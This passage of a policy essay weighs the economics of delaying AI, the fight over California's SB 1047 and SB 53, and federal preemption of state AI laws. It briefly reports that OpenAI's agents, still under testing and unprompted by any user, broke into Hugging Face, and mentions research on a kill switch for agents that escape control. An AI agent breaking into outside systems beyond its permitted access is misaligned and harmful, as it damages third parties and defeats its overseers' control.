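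*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues for keeping people in charge of research and answers the objection that this would cost lives. Doctors can use a treatment discovered by AI once it has worked in trials, even if nobody can explain it yet, just as they used general anaesthesia for more than a century without an explanation. The paper concedes that explaining such treatments takes time away from finding new ones.

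Murder normally means killing somebody on purpose, and a legislator who votes for safety tests does not want anyone to die. If failing to prevent a death were murder, an investor who bought a stake in a games company when the money could have paid for malaria nets would be guilty too. Andreessen's standard would also implicate AI companies, because a company that rushed out a system that killed people would have a more direct part in their deaths than a regulator has in deaths from disease. Still, a government that delays a good treatment should count the people who die waiting for it, even if their deaths are not murder.

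### The break-even point

As an illustration, suppose AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then lead to 60 million deaths, while extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. The first number is about 0.7% of the second, so the delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.7 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.3%. If AI could prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.07 points would be enough.

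The number of deaths is fairly certain. Using Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, barely changes the result. The share that AI could prevent is much less certain. To prevent every death, AI would have to end ageing, accidents and war worldwide on the day it arrived, so the break-even point could not be much higher than 0.7 points.

Counting years of life lowers the break-even point. Most people who die in a given year are old, so suppose that saving them adds ten years each on average. Bostrom estimates that extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. The delay would then take 600 million years of life and extinction would take 328 billion, which lowers the break-even point to about 0.18 points. If AI also cured ageing, the people it saved could expect to live as long as everyone else, and the figure would go back up to 0.7.

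If future generations count, a much smaller reduction in extinction risk is enough to justify a delay. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that every second of delay in settling the galaxies around ours loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. He still concluded that reducing extinction risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny part of what the future could hold, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that standard, a one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by about one in a billion.

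| What the calculation counts | Reduction in extinction risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| Present lives, if AI prevents every death | 0.7 percentage points |
| Present lives, if AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.07 points |
| Years of life, if AI prevents every death and each person saved lives ten more years | 0.18 points |
| Present lives plus ten future people for each person alive, if AI prevents every death | 0.07 points |
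| Everyone who could ever live, following Bostrom (2003) | 0.0000001 points |

Someone who rejects the bottom row because they think people who are never born lose nothing still needs to estimate how much a year's delay would reduce the risk from AI. Suppose they think AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and that another year of safety work would remove a tenth of that risk. The delay would then lower the risk by one percentage point, which justifies it even if AI would prevent every death. If they put the initial risk at 1%, the delay would lower it by only 0.1 points and would be worthwhile only if AI would prevent less than about a seventh of deaths.

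Both assume that the delay works. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) has a similar calculation for pausing all science for a year. The pause is worthwhile if it postpones an added risk of more than about 0.13%, but never if the danger would arrive on schedule anyway. If one country paused AI while the rest kept working towards the same dangerous system, the pause could likewise lead to deaths without improving safety.

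### Growth, risk and longer lives

Andreessen also believed that everything good comes from growth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones built two simple models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) to examine how much risk of extinction people should accept for more growth.

In the first model, advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it carries a 1% or 2% risk of extinction. Jones admitted that the risk figures were "completely made up". He valued a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what the average American consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% AI adds, so people should keep using it. A 2% risk is as bad as losing 12%, so they should stop immediately.

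As people get richer, they have more to lose. If using the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on their risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With a risk aversion of 1, they should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

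In the second model, the risk of extinction comes all at once, when people adopt AI. AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

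At a level of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much money can improve a year of life. Extra years do not lose their value in the same way. Andreessen's argument about lives is therefore much stronger than his argument about growth, which takes up far more of the manifesto.

But 29% is the most risk worth taking only if the alternative is never to use AI, so it is not an argument against waiting for a safer version. Suppose the risk is 20% today and would be 18% in a year. Under Jones's model, using AI today is better than never using it, but lowering the risk by two percentage points would do nearly three times as much good as the year's delay would do harm, even if AI would prevent every death. Jones noted that it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*,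 extended the model to include pauses, and after correcting an error in the code in August 2025 found that some pause was best in certain cases.

Jones also found, to his surprise, that caring more about the distant future can justify taking more risk. If people live twice as long, the population eventually doubles and stays that way, which in one of his examples would justify up to a 50% chance of extinction. The apparent conflict with Bostrom's 2003 paper arises because the people in Jones's example have only one chance at longer lives. If they could wait a year and get longer lives more safely, they would lose only one year of a permanent benefit, and Bostrom's preference for safety would hold.

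Safety can also come from spending money instead of slowing AI. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Jones (2025) concluded in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified in most of his scenarios, even with no weight given to future generations. For comparison, he estimated that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

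### Surgery for a fatal disease

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only people alive today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. He assumes the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would raise life expectancy unless the chance that it would kill everyone was above 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives a life expectancy of about 40 years.

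The threshold depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold under Bostrom's formula would be 33%. Like Jones's calculation, this one compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom therefore also considers waiting while safety research lowers the risk, and finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most.

He overstates how many people would die during a delay, though. He turned 40 years of remaining life into a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the number he cites. Most people die towards the end of those 40 years. Suppose the risk is 20% today and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. His formula then gives a best delay of about 3.2 years, by which time the risk is just under 10%. With the actual death rate,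 it gives more than eight years, by which time the risk is about 3%. The ageing of today's population would shorten that delay slightly.

Bostrom's best point is about when to pause. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full release. He warns that an earlier pause might seem pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again. It might also exempt the military, or let chips pile up so that progress is explosive when it resumes. He accepts that people's interests differ, because the old and the sick have less time to wait than the young. He does not recommend a specific policy.

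Waiting also leaves people exposed to other dangers. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) pointed out that safe superintelligence could reduce other risks, such as those from synthetic biology, so a delay helps only if AI is dangerous enough compared with those risks. As Bostrom summarises it, Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain in safety outweighs the risk of some other catastrophe in the meantime. For example, if another year would raise the chance of a safe launch from 90% to 91%, an improvement of about 1.1%, it is worth waiting if the chance of another catastrophe that year is below 1.1%.

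Some readers took Bostrom's paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as a call to hurry. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called its accelerationism abhorrent. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should favour speed more than younger people do, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote its surgery comparison in favour of acceleration and ignore the assumptions behind it. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse counting only existing people as his overall view, though it might be part of a better one.

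All these calculations need a figure for how much safer a year of research would make AI, and nobody has measured it. Gan's study of speed limits proposed in 2026 shows how valuable a good answer would be. In one plan, a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety and then follows its original schedule about a year late. Computing power quadruples each year in this scenario, so research that would have taken half of it now takes an eighth, and safety work can use the rest. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but they lose all of it for the first two years, so this plan would take AI away from the hospital that kept it under the simpler pause. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and someone who starts from 5% has much less to gain.

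### Housing, nuclear power and lasting mistakes

Andreessen had good reason to distrust delay. In the manifesto, he recalls that in 1973 Richard Nixon called for 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000, which the country never built, partly because of their cost. Coal plants supplied much of the electricity instead, and their smoke killed people, most of whom would have lived if the power had been nuclear. Limits on housing do slower damage by forcing people to pay more rent, travel further or turn down a better job, and allowing new homes later does not undo the harm.

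But people can usually recover from a mistake in housing or nuclear power. A city can demolish a bad apartment block. The 1986 Chernobyl accident was far worse and left land around the plant uninhabitable for decades, but engineers elsewhere could study it and make their own reactors safer. Mistakes in many AI products are closer to the bad apartment block, because a company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. The history of housing is a fair warning against slow approval of such products, but an open-weight model is harder to correct once it is published.

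If people lost control of a superintelligent system, they might be unable to correct the mistake. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, treat an AI takeover as irreversible, which leaves no room for trial and error. They find that a planner with a realistic level of risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction. If the risk could not be eliminated, the planner might give up AI that can do all human work. Jones cites related work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that delaying a powerful technology can be best when some of its harm is permanent.

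Andreessen could reply that deaths during a delay are also irreversible. That is true, so the delay needs to actually reduce risk. A delay can also become hard to reverse. American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for about thirty years after the late 1970s. Bostrom worries that a short pause in AI could become a permanent ban. Legislators could reduce that danger by having the pause end on a fixed date unless they vote to renew it.

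## California's SB 1047 and the argument from startups

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator known for his housing laws, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. Andreessen's firm, a16z, campaigned against it that summer. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that the fight between AI safety experts and venture capitalists reminded him of the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*.

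### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 calculations to train, using computing that cost more than $100 million at market prices. People who fine-tuned a covered model, or adapted it by training it further, took on duties only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations costing more than $10 million.

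SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. The definition covered other harms of similar severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

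The bill required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety plan explaining how they would test for these dangers. They had to publish the plan, except for trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. Developers could not punish employees for taking concerns to the state. Local News Matters (2024) noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters opposing the bill but wrote little in them about this protection for whistleblowers.

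Only the attorney general could sue under the bill. If a violation hurt someone, led to property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. A court could also award damages.

Two invented companies show who would have had duties.

| | Small start-up | Large developer |
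|---|---|---|
| What it does | Fine-tunes someone else's covered model | Trains a new model from scratch |
| Calculations used | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Cost of computing | $3 million | $300 million |
| Duties under the bill | None | Safety plan, shutdown, tests, audits, incident reports |
| Largest penalty for a first violation | None | $30 million |
| Largest penalty for a later violation | None | $90 million |

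The start-up could still be sued under ordinary law if its product injured someone. Under SB 1047, the large developer remained responsible for the start-up's version of the model and had to take reasonable care that other people's modifications would not lead to a critical harm. That gave the large developer a reason to be careful about what it released, and the start-up depended on those releases.

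### The campaign against it

Anjney Midha, then a general partner at a16z, explained the firm's objections in an interview on its website, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), and urged listeners to call their representatives. The firm also set up a campaign website with a form letter for voters. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the firm claimed on the site that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development".

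Y Combinator, which funds and trains young start-ups, organised its own letter. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that more than 140 companies signed it. On 1 July, Wiener (2024) answered both firms in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, complaining that neither had sent him detailed proposals for improving the bill. A month later, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied with a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy.

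### Liability for a general tool

Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer". He argued that a model is a neutral tool, like a database, and that the law should pursue the people who misuse it. He compared SB 1047 to holding carmakers liable for every accident caused by a driver who had modified the car.

But Midha's principle would give AI developers a protection that carmakers don't have, since carmakers do have to pay when a badly designed car kills someone. The final bill held AI developers to a similar standard. They had to take reasonable care and were liable only for harm that their model caused or "materially enabled". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's backers, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a developer was not responsible if a criminal could have built the same weapon just as easily without the model.

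Wiener pointed out that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever the model's size. Ramaswamy answered that software contracts usually limit such claims. That is a good reply when a customer loses money, but someone killed in an attack on the power grid has probably never signed a contract with the developer. Ramaswamy was right that the bill created new obligations, because no existing law made a developer hire an auditor or publish a safety plan.

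Wiener also made the bill sound narrower than it was by writing that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), earlier versions let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm had occurred. Wiener removed most of that power in August at the request of Anthropic, one of the developers the bill would have covered. Even the final version allowed penalties for property damage far short of a catastrophe.

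### Could a developer go to jail?

Y Combinator's letter falsely claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software," though the claim had a basis in the bill's text. Until August, the bill required developers to certify their compliance to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* noted that perjury can bring up to four years in prison.

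Perjury means stating something as true while knowing that it is false. Suppose an executive certifies that a model cannot help anyone make nerve gas, and a chemist later proves her wrong. She committed perjury if she had read a report showing that the model gave working instructions before she certified it, but not if she believed the test results. Wiener made this distinction in his reply. Brookings agreed and added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury because intent is hard to prove.

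Midha used the threat more loosely. He said that no rational founder or academic would "risk jail time or financial ruin" to advance AI, though hardly any academic could spend $100 million on a model. Ramaswamy was more careful, and raised an ordinary and reasonable objection to a disclosure rule. He accepted that perjury requires knowing that a statement is false, but worried about asking executives to swear to something as uncertain as the size of a future disaster. They would protect themselves by listing every danger they could think of, which would tell the state very little.

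In August Wiener replaced the bill's perjury penalties with civil ones, Campus Technology reported in *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Under the version that reached the governor, nobody could have been jailed for a false certification alone.

### Open-weight models

Midha predicted that the bill would leave open-source AI research in America "completely crushed". One reason was that the bill required developers to be able to shut down their models, which critics called a kill switch. Developers can't do this for copies that other people have downloaded.

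Wiener replied that the shutdown requirement applied only to models under the developer's control. Ramaswamy read the text more closely and found that this limit applied to modified versions but not to the original model. Brookings thought the wording was ambiguous, and in August Wiener added the missing limit. Ramaswamy's other complaint, that hackers could exploit a kill switch, was weaker because the bill did not require developers to put a hidden mechanism in the model. They could comply by switching off the servers.

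The amendment did not remove the bill's main effect on open-weight models. Brookings cited evidence that people could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that knew this and released a model able to help build a biological weapon might have failed to take reasonable care. The bill would therefore have discouraged some open releases, and preventing releases like this one was one of its purposes. Whether discouraging a release did harm depends on how dangerous the model was.

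People without Andreessen's financial interests shared some of this concern. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which develop or host open software, supported the aim of responsible AI but asked Wiener to change the bill so that it would not harm the open-source community. Critics quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* feared that Meta would stop publishing its models to avoid liability, which would hurt the start-ups that built on them. This was the best form of the argument from start-ups, because it holds even if the bill placed no duties on them.

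### Little Tech against the incumbents

The claim that the bill applied directly to start-ups was much weaker. Ramaswamy wrote that early-stage companies' training costs "routinely exceed" $100 million, and his evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors. But a company can raise $300 million and spend it on salaries, customers and several models without spending $100 million on computing for any one of them.

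Ramaswamy also warned that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would come under the law. Brookings concluded that he had misread the definition of a developer. He was right that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, only a minimum number of calculations, and Wiener added a $10 million floor two weeks after Ramaswamy's letter. Ramaswamy also counted at least three existing models above the fine-tuning threshold and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. But their developers had trained those models from scratch, so the higher threshold of 10^26 calculations applied. By Wiener's account, no publicly released model had reached that threshold, so none was covered yet.

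Midha made a better point about thresholds ageing. He compared the number of calculations to the amount of steel in a car, which is a poor guide to what the car can do. He argued that as computing gets cheaper, a threshold meant for giants would cover small companies, and that adding a minimum cost would not help. But a minimum cost would have exempted many of those companies. If computing prices fell by 30% a year, a $100 million training run would cost about $24 million four years later, and a start-up that paid for it then would be exempt. A cheap but dangerous model would be exempt too, so the cost threshold protected start-ups by making the public somewhat less safe.

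Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" because large companies have lawyers and lobbyists who can turn complicated rules to their advantage. Four days after Wiener's letter, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) published *The Little Tech Agenda*, which made the same argument about government in general. They called bad government policies the main threat to "Little Tech," their name for start-ups. In their account, successful companies "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by getting politicians to pass rules that new competitors can't meet. They promised to support politicians who helped start-ups and oppose those who did not, regardless of party.

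This agenda is the campaign's clearest link to "It's Time to Build". Andreessen wrote the essay and helped write the agenda, and both attack regulatory capture. The agenda defends the freedom "to build the future" and blames capture for decades of slow productivity growth. But in 2020 he listed capture as one of several causes and asked government to build things too.

Regulatory capture is a poor explanation of SB 1047, because most of the companies that were supposed to benefit, the "bootleggers" in the Baptists and bootleggers model Andreessen used in 2023, lobbied against it. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents. OpenAI argued that the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", according to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*. Andreessen, a champion of Little Tech, was on the same side as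 Meta, one of the largest incumbents, and sits on its board.

A law can still favour large companies that dislike it, because they can more easily absorb a fixed cost such as a yearly audit. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who was not speaking for a large company, also thought the bill might "protect the Big Tech". But the bill imposed duties only on companies that spent more than $100 million on computing to train a model, or more than $10 million to fine-tune one. Both amounts are far more than the startup in a garage that Andreessen and Horowitz describe would spend.

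Ramaswamy's letter, by contrast, could have come from almost any company facing a costly new rule. Apart from its complaints about big companies' lawyers, it deals with vague definitions, confidential documents, contract law and the US Constitution. He argued that the bill burdened trade between states, and that companies could escape it by moving away because nothing in it required a developer to do business in California. The second claim weakens the first, because a law that companies can avoid by moving burdens other states much less. Wiener answered that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, but the final text's definition of a developer omitted that condition, so a court would probably have had to settle the matter.

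### "Science fiction" and the problem of testing

Midha dismissed the dangers the bill addressed as "largely science fiction and theoretical". He said legislators should worry about criminals who use AI for phishing and deepfakes, and invest in defences against them. Ramaswamy added that building weapons of mass destruction and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes, so the bill would add almost nothing.

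A group of free-market organisations and individuals objected to an early version of the bill in different terms. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* accused Wiener of applying the precautionary principle and forcing developers to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The manifesto also lists the precautionary principle as an enemy, but free-market writers had attacked it for decades, so the letter's use of the phrase isn't evidence that the group took it from Andreessen. The claim about a guarantee was exaggerated, because the bill asked for "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than certainty. Wiener later changed this to the more familiar standard of reasonable care.

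The better objection was that nobody knew how to test a model properly. Ramaswamy complained about the lack of standard safety measures, as did some House Science Committee Democrats, who called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". SB 1047 partly avoided the problem by letting developers design their own tests. Developers therefore couldn't be sure what a court would accept, but a company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous also has a reason to take care before releasing it.

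In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was a harder case for a16z's position. The attack was much smaller than the critical harms in the bill, and it didn't show that warnings about weapons of mass destruction were right. But Midha wanted the law to target malicious users, and no user had ordered this attack. Ramaswamy had objected to rules that apply before a company sells its product, because American technology companies had always been free to experiment until then. OpenAI was still testing the agents when they attacked. A law based on either man's principle would have required little of OpenAI before the attack.

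### The veto

The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, AI researchers who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Anthropic and Elon Musk backed it cautiously, and Vitalik Buterin praised it, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

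Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He also complained that it imposed strict standards on large systems even for basic tasks, and ignored whether a system handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. He wanted a law based on better evidence.

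Some of this resembles a16z's case. Newsom and Midha both distrusted a threshold based on computing power, and both thought how people used a model mattered more. But Newsom's worry about small models would support regulating more companies, which a16z would have liked even less. He did not mention perjury, open-source software or regulatory capture. He rejected the claim that the danger was imaginary, writing that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He also thought the state might need to act alone if Congress did nothing.

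Some supporters of the bill did not believe Newsom's explanation for his veto. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that Newsom thought the bill covered too little and suspected a political calculation. a16z had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to the governor, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Prominent Democrats also opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi, who called it "ill informed". Newsom therefore had political reasons for a veto even without a16z. Nobody has shown which of these reasons mattered most to him.

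### SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, for recommendations, and Wiener drew on their report for a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) called the bill's requirements "commonsense guardrails". National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the requirements, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

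| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 calculations and $100 million | Over 10^26 calculations |
| Who must publish a safety plan | Every covered developer | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
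| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may die or be badly hurt |
| Largest civil penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 mostly requires companies to explain their safety practices and lets them decide how much to do. It keeps SB 1047's protection for whistleblowers but, as *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* noted, does not make developers liable for harm their models cause. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for focusing only on the largest models, yet he signed a law that uses the same computing threshold and places its heaviest duties on the richest companies. This makes his stated reason for the veto harder to believe, though a crude threshold matters less when the duties are light.

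The revenue test especially benefits well-funded start-ups. Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in a round led by a16z, could spend $500 million training a model without having to publish a safety plan until its yearly revenue passed $500 million. SB 1047 would have covered that model before training began.

The industry was less hostile to SB 53 than it had been to SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Meta called it "a positive step" after Newsom signed it. Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, said it included "some thoughtful provisions" for start-ups, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. His main objection, quoted by GovTech, was that start-ups would face "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" if every state followed California's precedent. The American Innovators Network's *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom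 Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025) made the same complaint and used "Little Tech", a16z's name for start-ups.

McCune was describing a real problem, since a company with ten employees cannot easily follow 50 different laws. But SB 53 was a poor example of it, because almost no company that small trains a model with 10^26 calculations. His objection had also shifted from what the rules required to which government made them, and a16z was by then supporting attempts in Washington to override state laws.

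The predicted exodus from California did not happen either. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of all American venture capital, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Half of that money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the figure is weak evidence about small start-ups, and SB 1047 would have been a heavier burden than SB 53. Still, investors did not treat SB 53, the first state law on frontier models, as a reason to leave.

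After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other companies' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that Newsom ordered research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape control. SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled.

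On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that it had knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He relied on the state's older laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found.

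The allegations are unproven, but the lawsuit supports Wiener's claim that developers already faced liability under existing law. It also gives some support to Ramaswamy, who thought existing law was enough. But if Bonta wins, the court will have decided, months after the attack, what safeguards OpenAI should have had. SB 1047 would have required the company to write down its safeguards before it trained the model.

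## Federal preemption and campaign money, 2025 to 2026

In July 2024, the month they published the Little Tech agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz announced on their podcast that they were backing Donald Trump for president. Andreessen had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016. They objected to Joe Biden's treatment of cryptocurrency companies and to his proposal to tax very rich people on gains on assets they had not yet sold. They also objected to his October 2023 executive order on AI. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but did not require permission to release a model.

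Mike Masnick's June 2026 Techdirt article, *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, quotes the podcast at length. Andreessen said that over a three-hour dinner he and Horowitz had "confirmed" Trump's AI policy, which included repealing Biden's order. Horowitz compared regulating AI in advance to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build an uncontrollable one that went 500 miles an hour. That comparison fits a ban, but Biden's order didn't ban anything. Although Andreessen had spent much of 2023 arguing that AI was not scary, Horowitz admired Trump's view that it is "very scary" but that America has to win because a Chinese victory would be worse.

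Andreessen and Horowitz base their account of Biden's intentions on private meetings. On the podcast, Horowitz said White House officials were sure that only a few companies would be able to field large models. Later in 2024, Andreessen described a deliberate push to centralise AI and called it "absolutely horrifying". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied "True" to a clip of this in March 2026, as MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, reported with approval. Sacks did not work for Biden, so his agreement adds little evidence. An investor in start-ups had reason to worry that officials who expected a few giants might write rules to suit them, but that expectation doesn't show that the officials planned to concentrate the industry.

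### "Build, Baby, Build!"

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three weeks later, in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would be won by building things such as power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". In July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which used the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" for its proposals to speed up permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants.

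Both texts sound like Andreessen, but neither mentions him or his essay. A more obvious source for the plan's slogan is "Drill, baby, drill", which Republicans have chanted at rallies since 2008. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the plan's main author was Dean Ball. Ball came to the White House from a think tank, not from a16z.

Andreessen did have ways to reach both men's offices. He had put money into Vance's venture capital fund, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at a16z, became a White House adviser on AI. By February 2026 a16z was "regularly the first outside call" for top White House officials considering a move on AI, according to current and former aides quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). That is good evidence that the firm influenced policy, but not that it supplied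 the wording of a speech a year earlier, and politicians were promising to build things long before Andreessen's 2020 essay.

The 2020 essay also never presented building and safety as opposed. Vance's contrast between them is closer to Andreessen's 2023 writing, and it is a poor one, because testing a model does not delay the construction of a power station. The Action Plan itself called for a government centre to test frontier models for national security risks. Its policies resemble a16z's more than its slogan resembles the essay, since it supported open-weight models and proposed withholding federal AI money from states with burdensome AI laws.

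### The attempts to override state laws

Congress had just fought over those state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, using Congress's constitutional power to override state law, known as preemption. Some Republicans disliked it, and Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* described people on the right becoming nervous about what might go wrong during a decade without rules.

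On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had abandoned a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's champion. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the moratorium had clearly failed. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) recounts that supporters next tried and failed to attach preemption to the yearly defence bill.

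Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. Within days, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) pointed out that a president cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the later dispute.

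The courts have decided very little. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires giving people notice. The case may have contributed to the change, although Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that existing federal law overrides laws like Colorado's wherever they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

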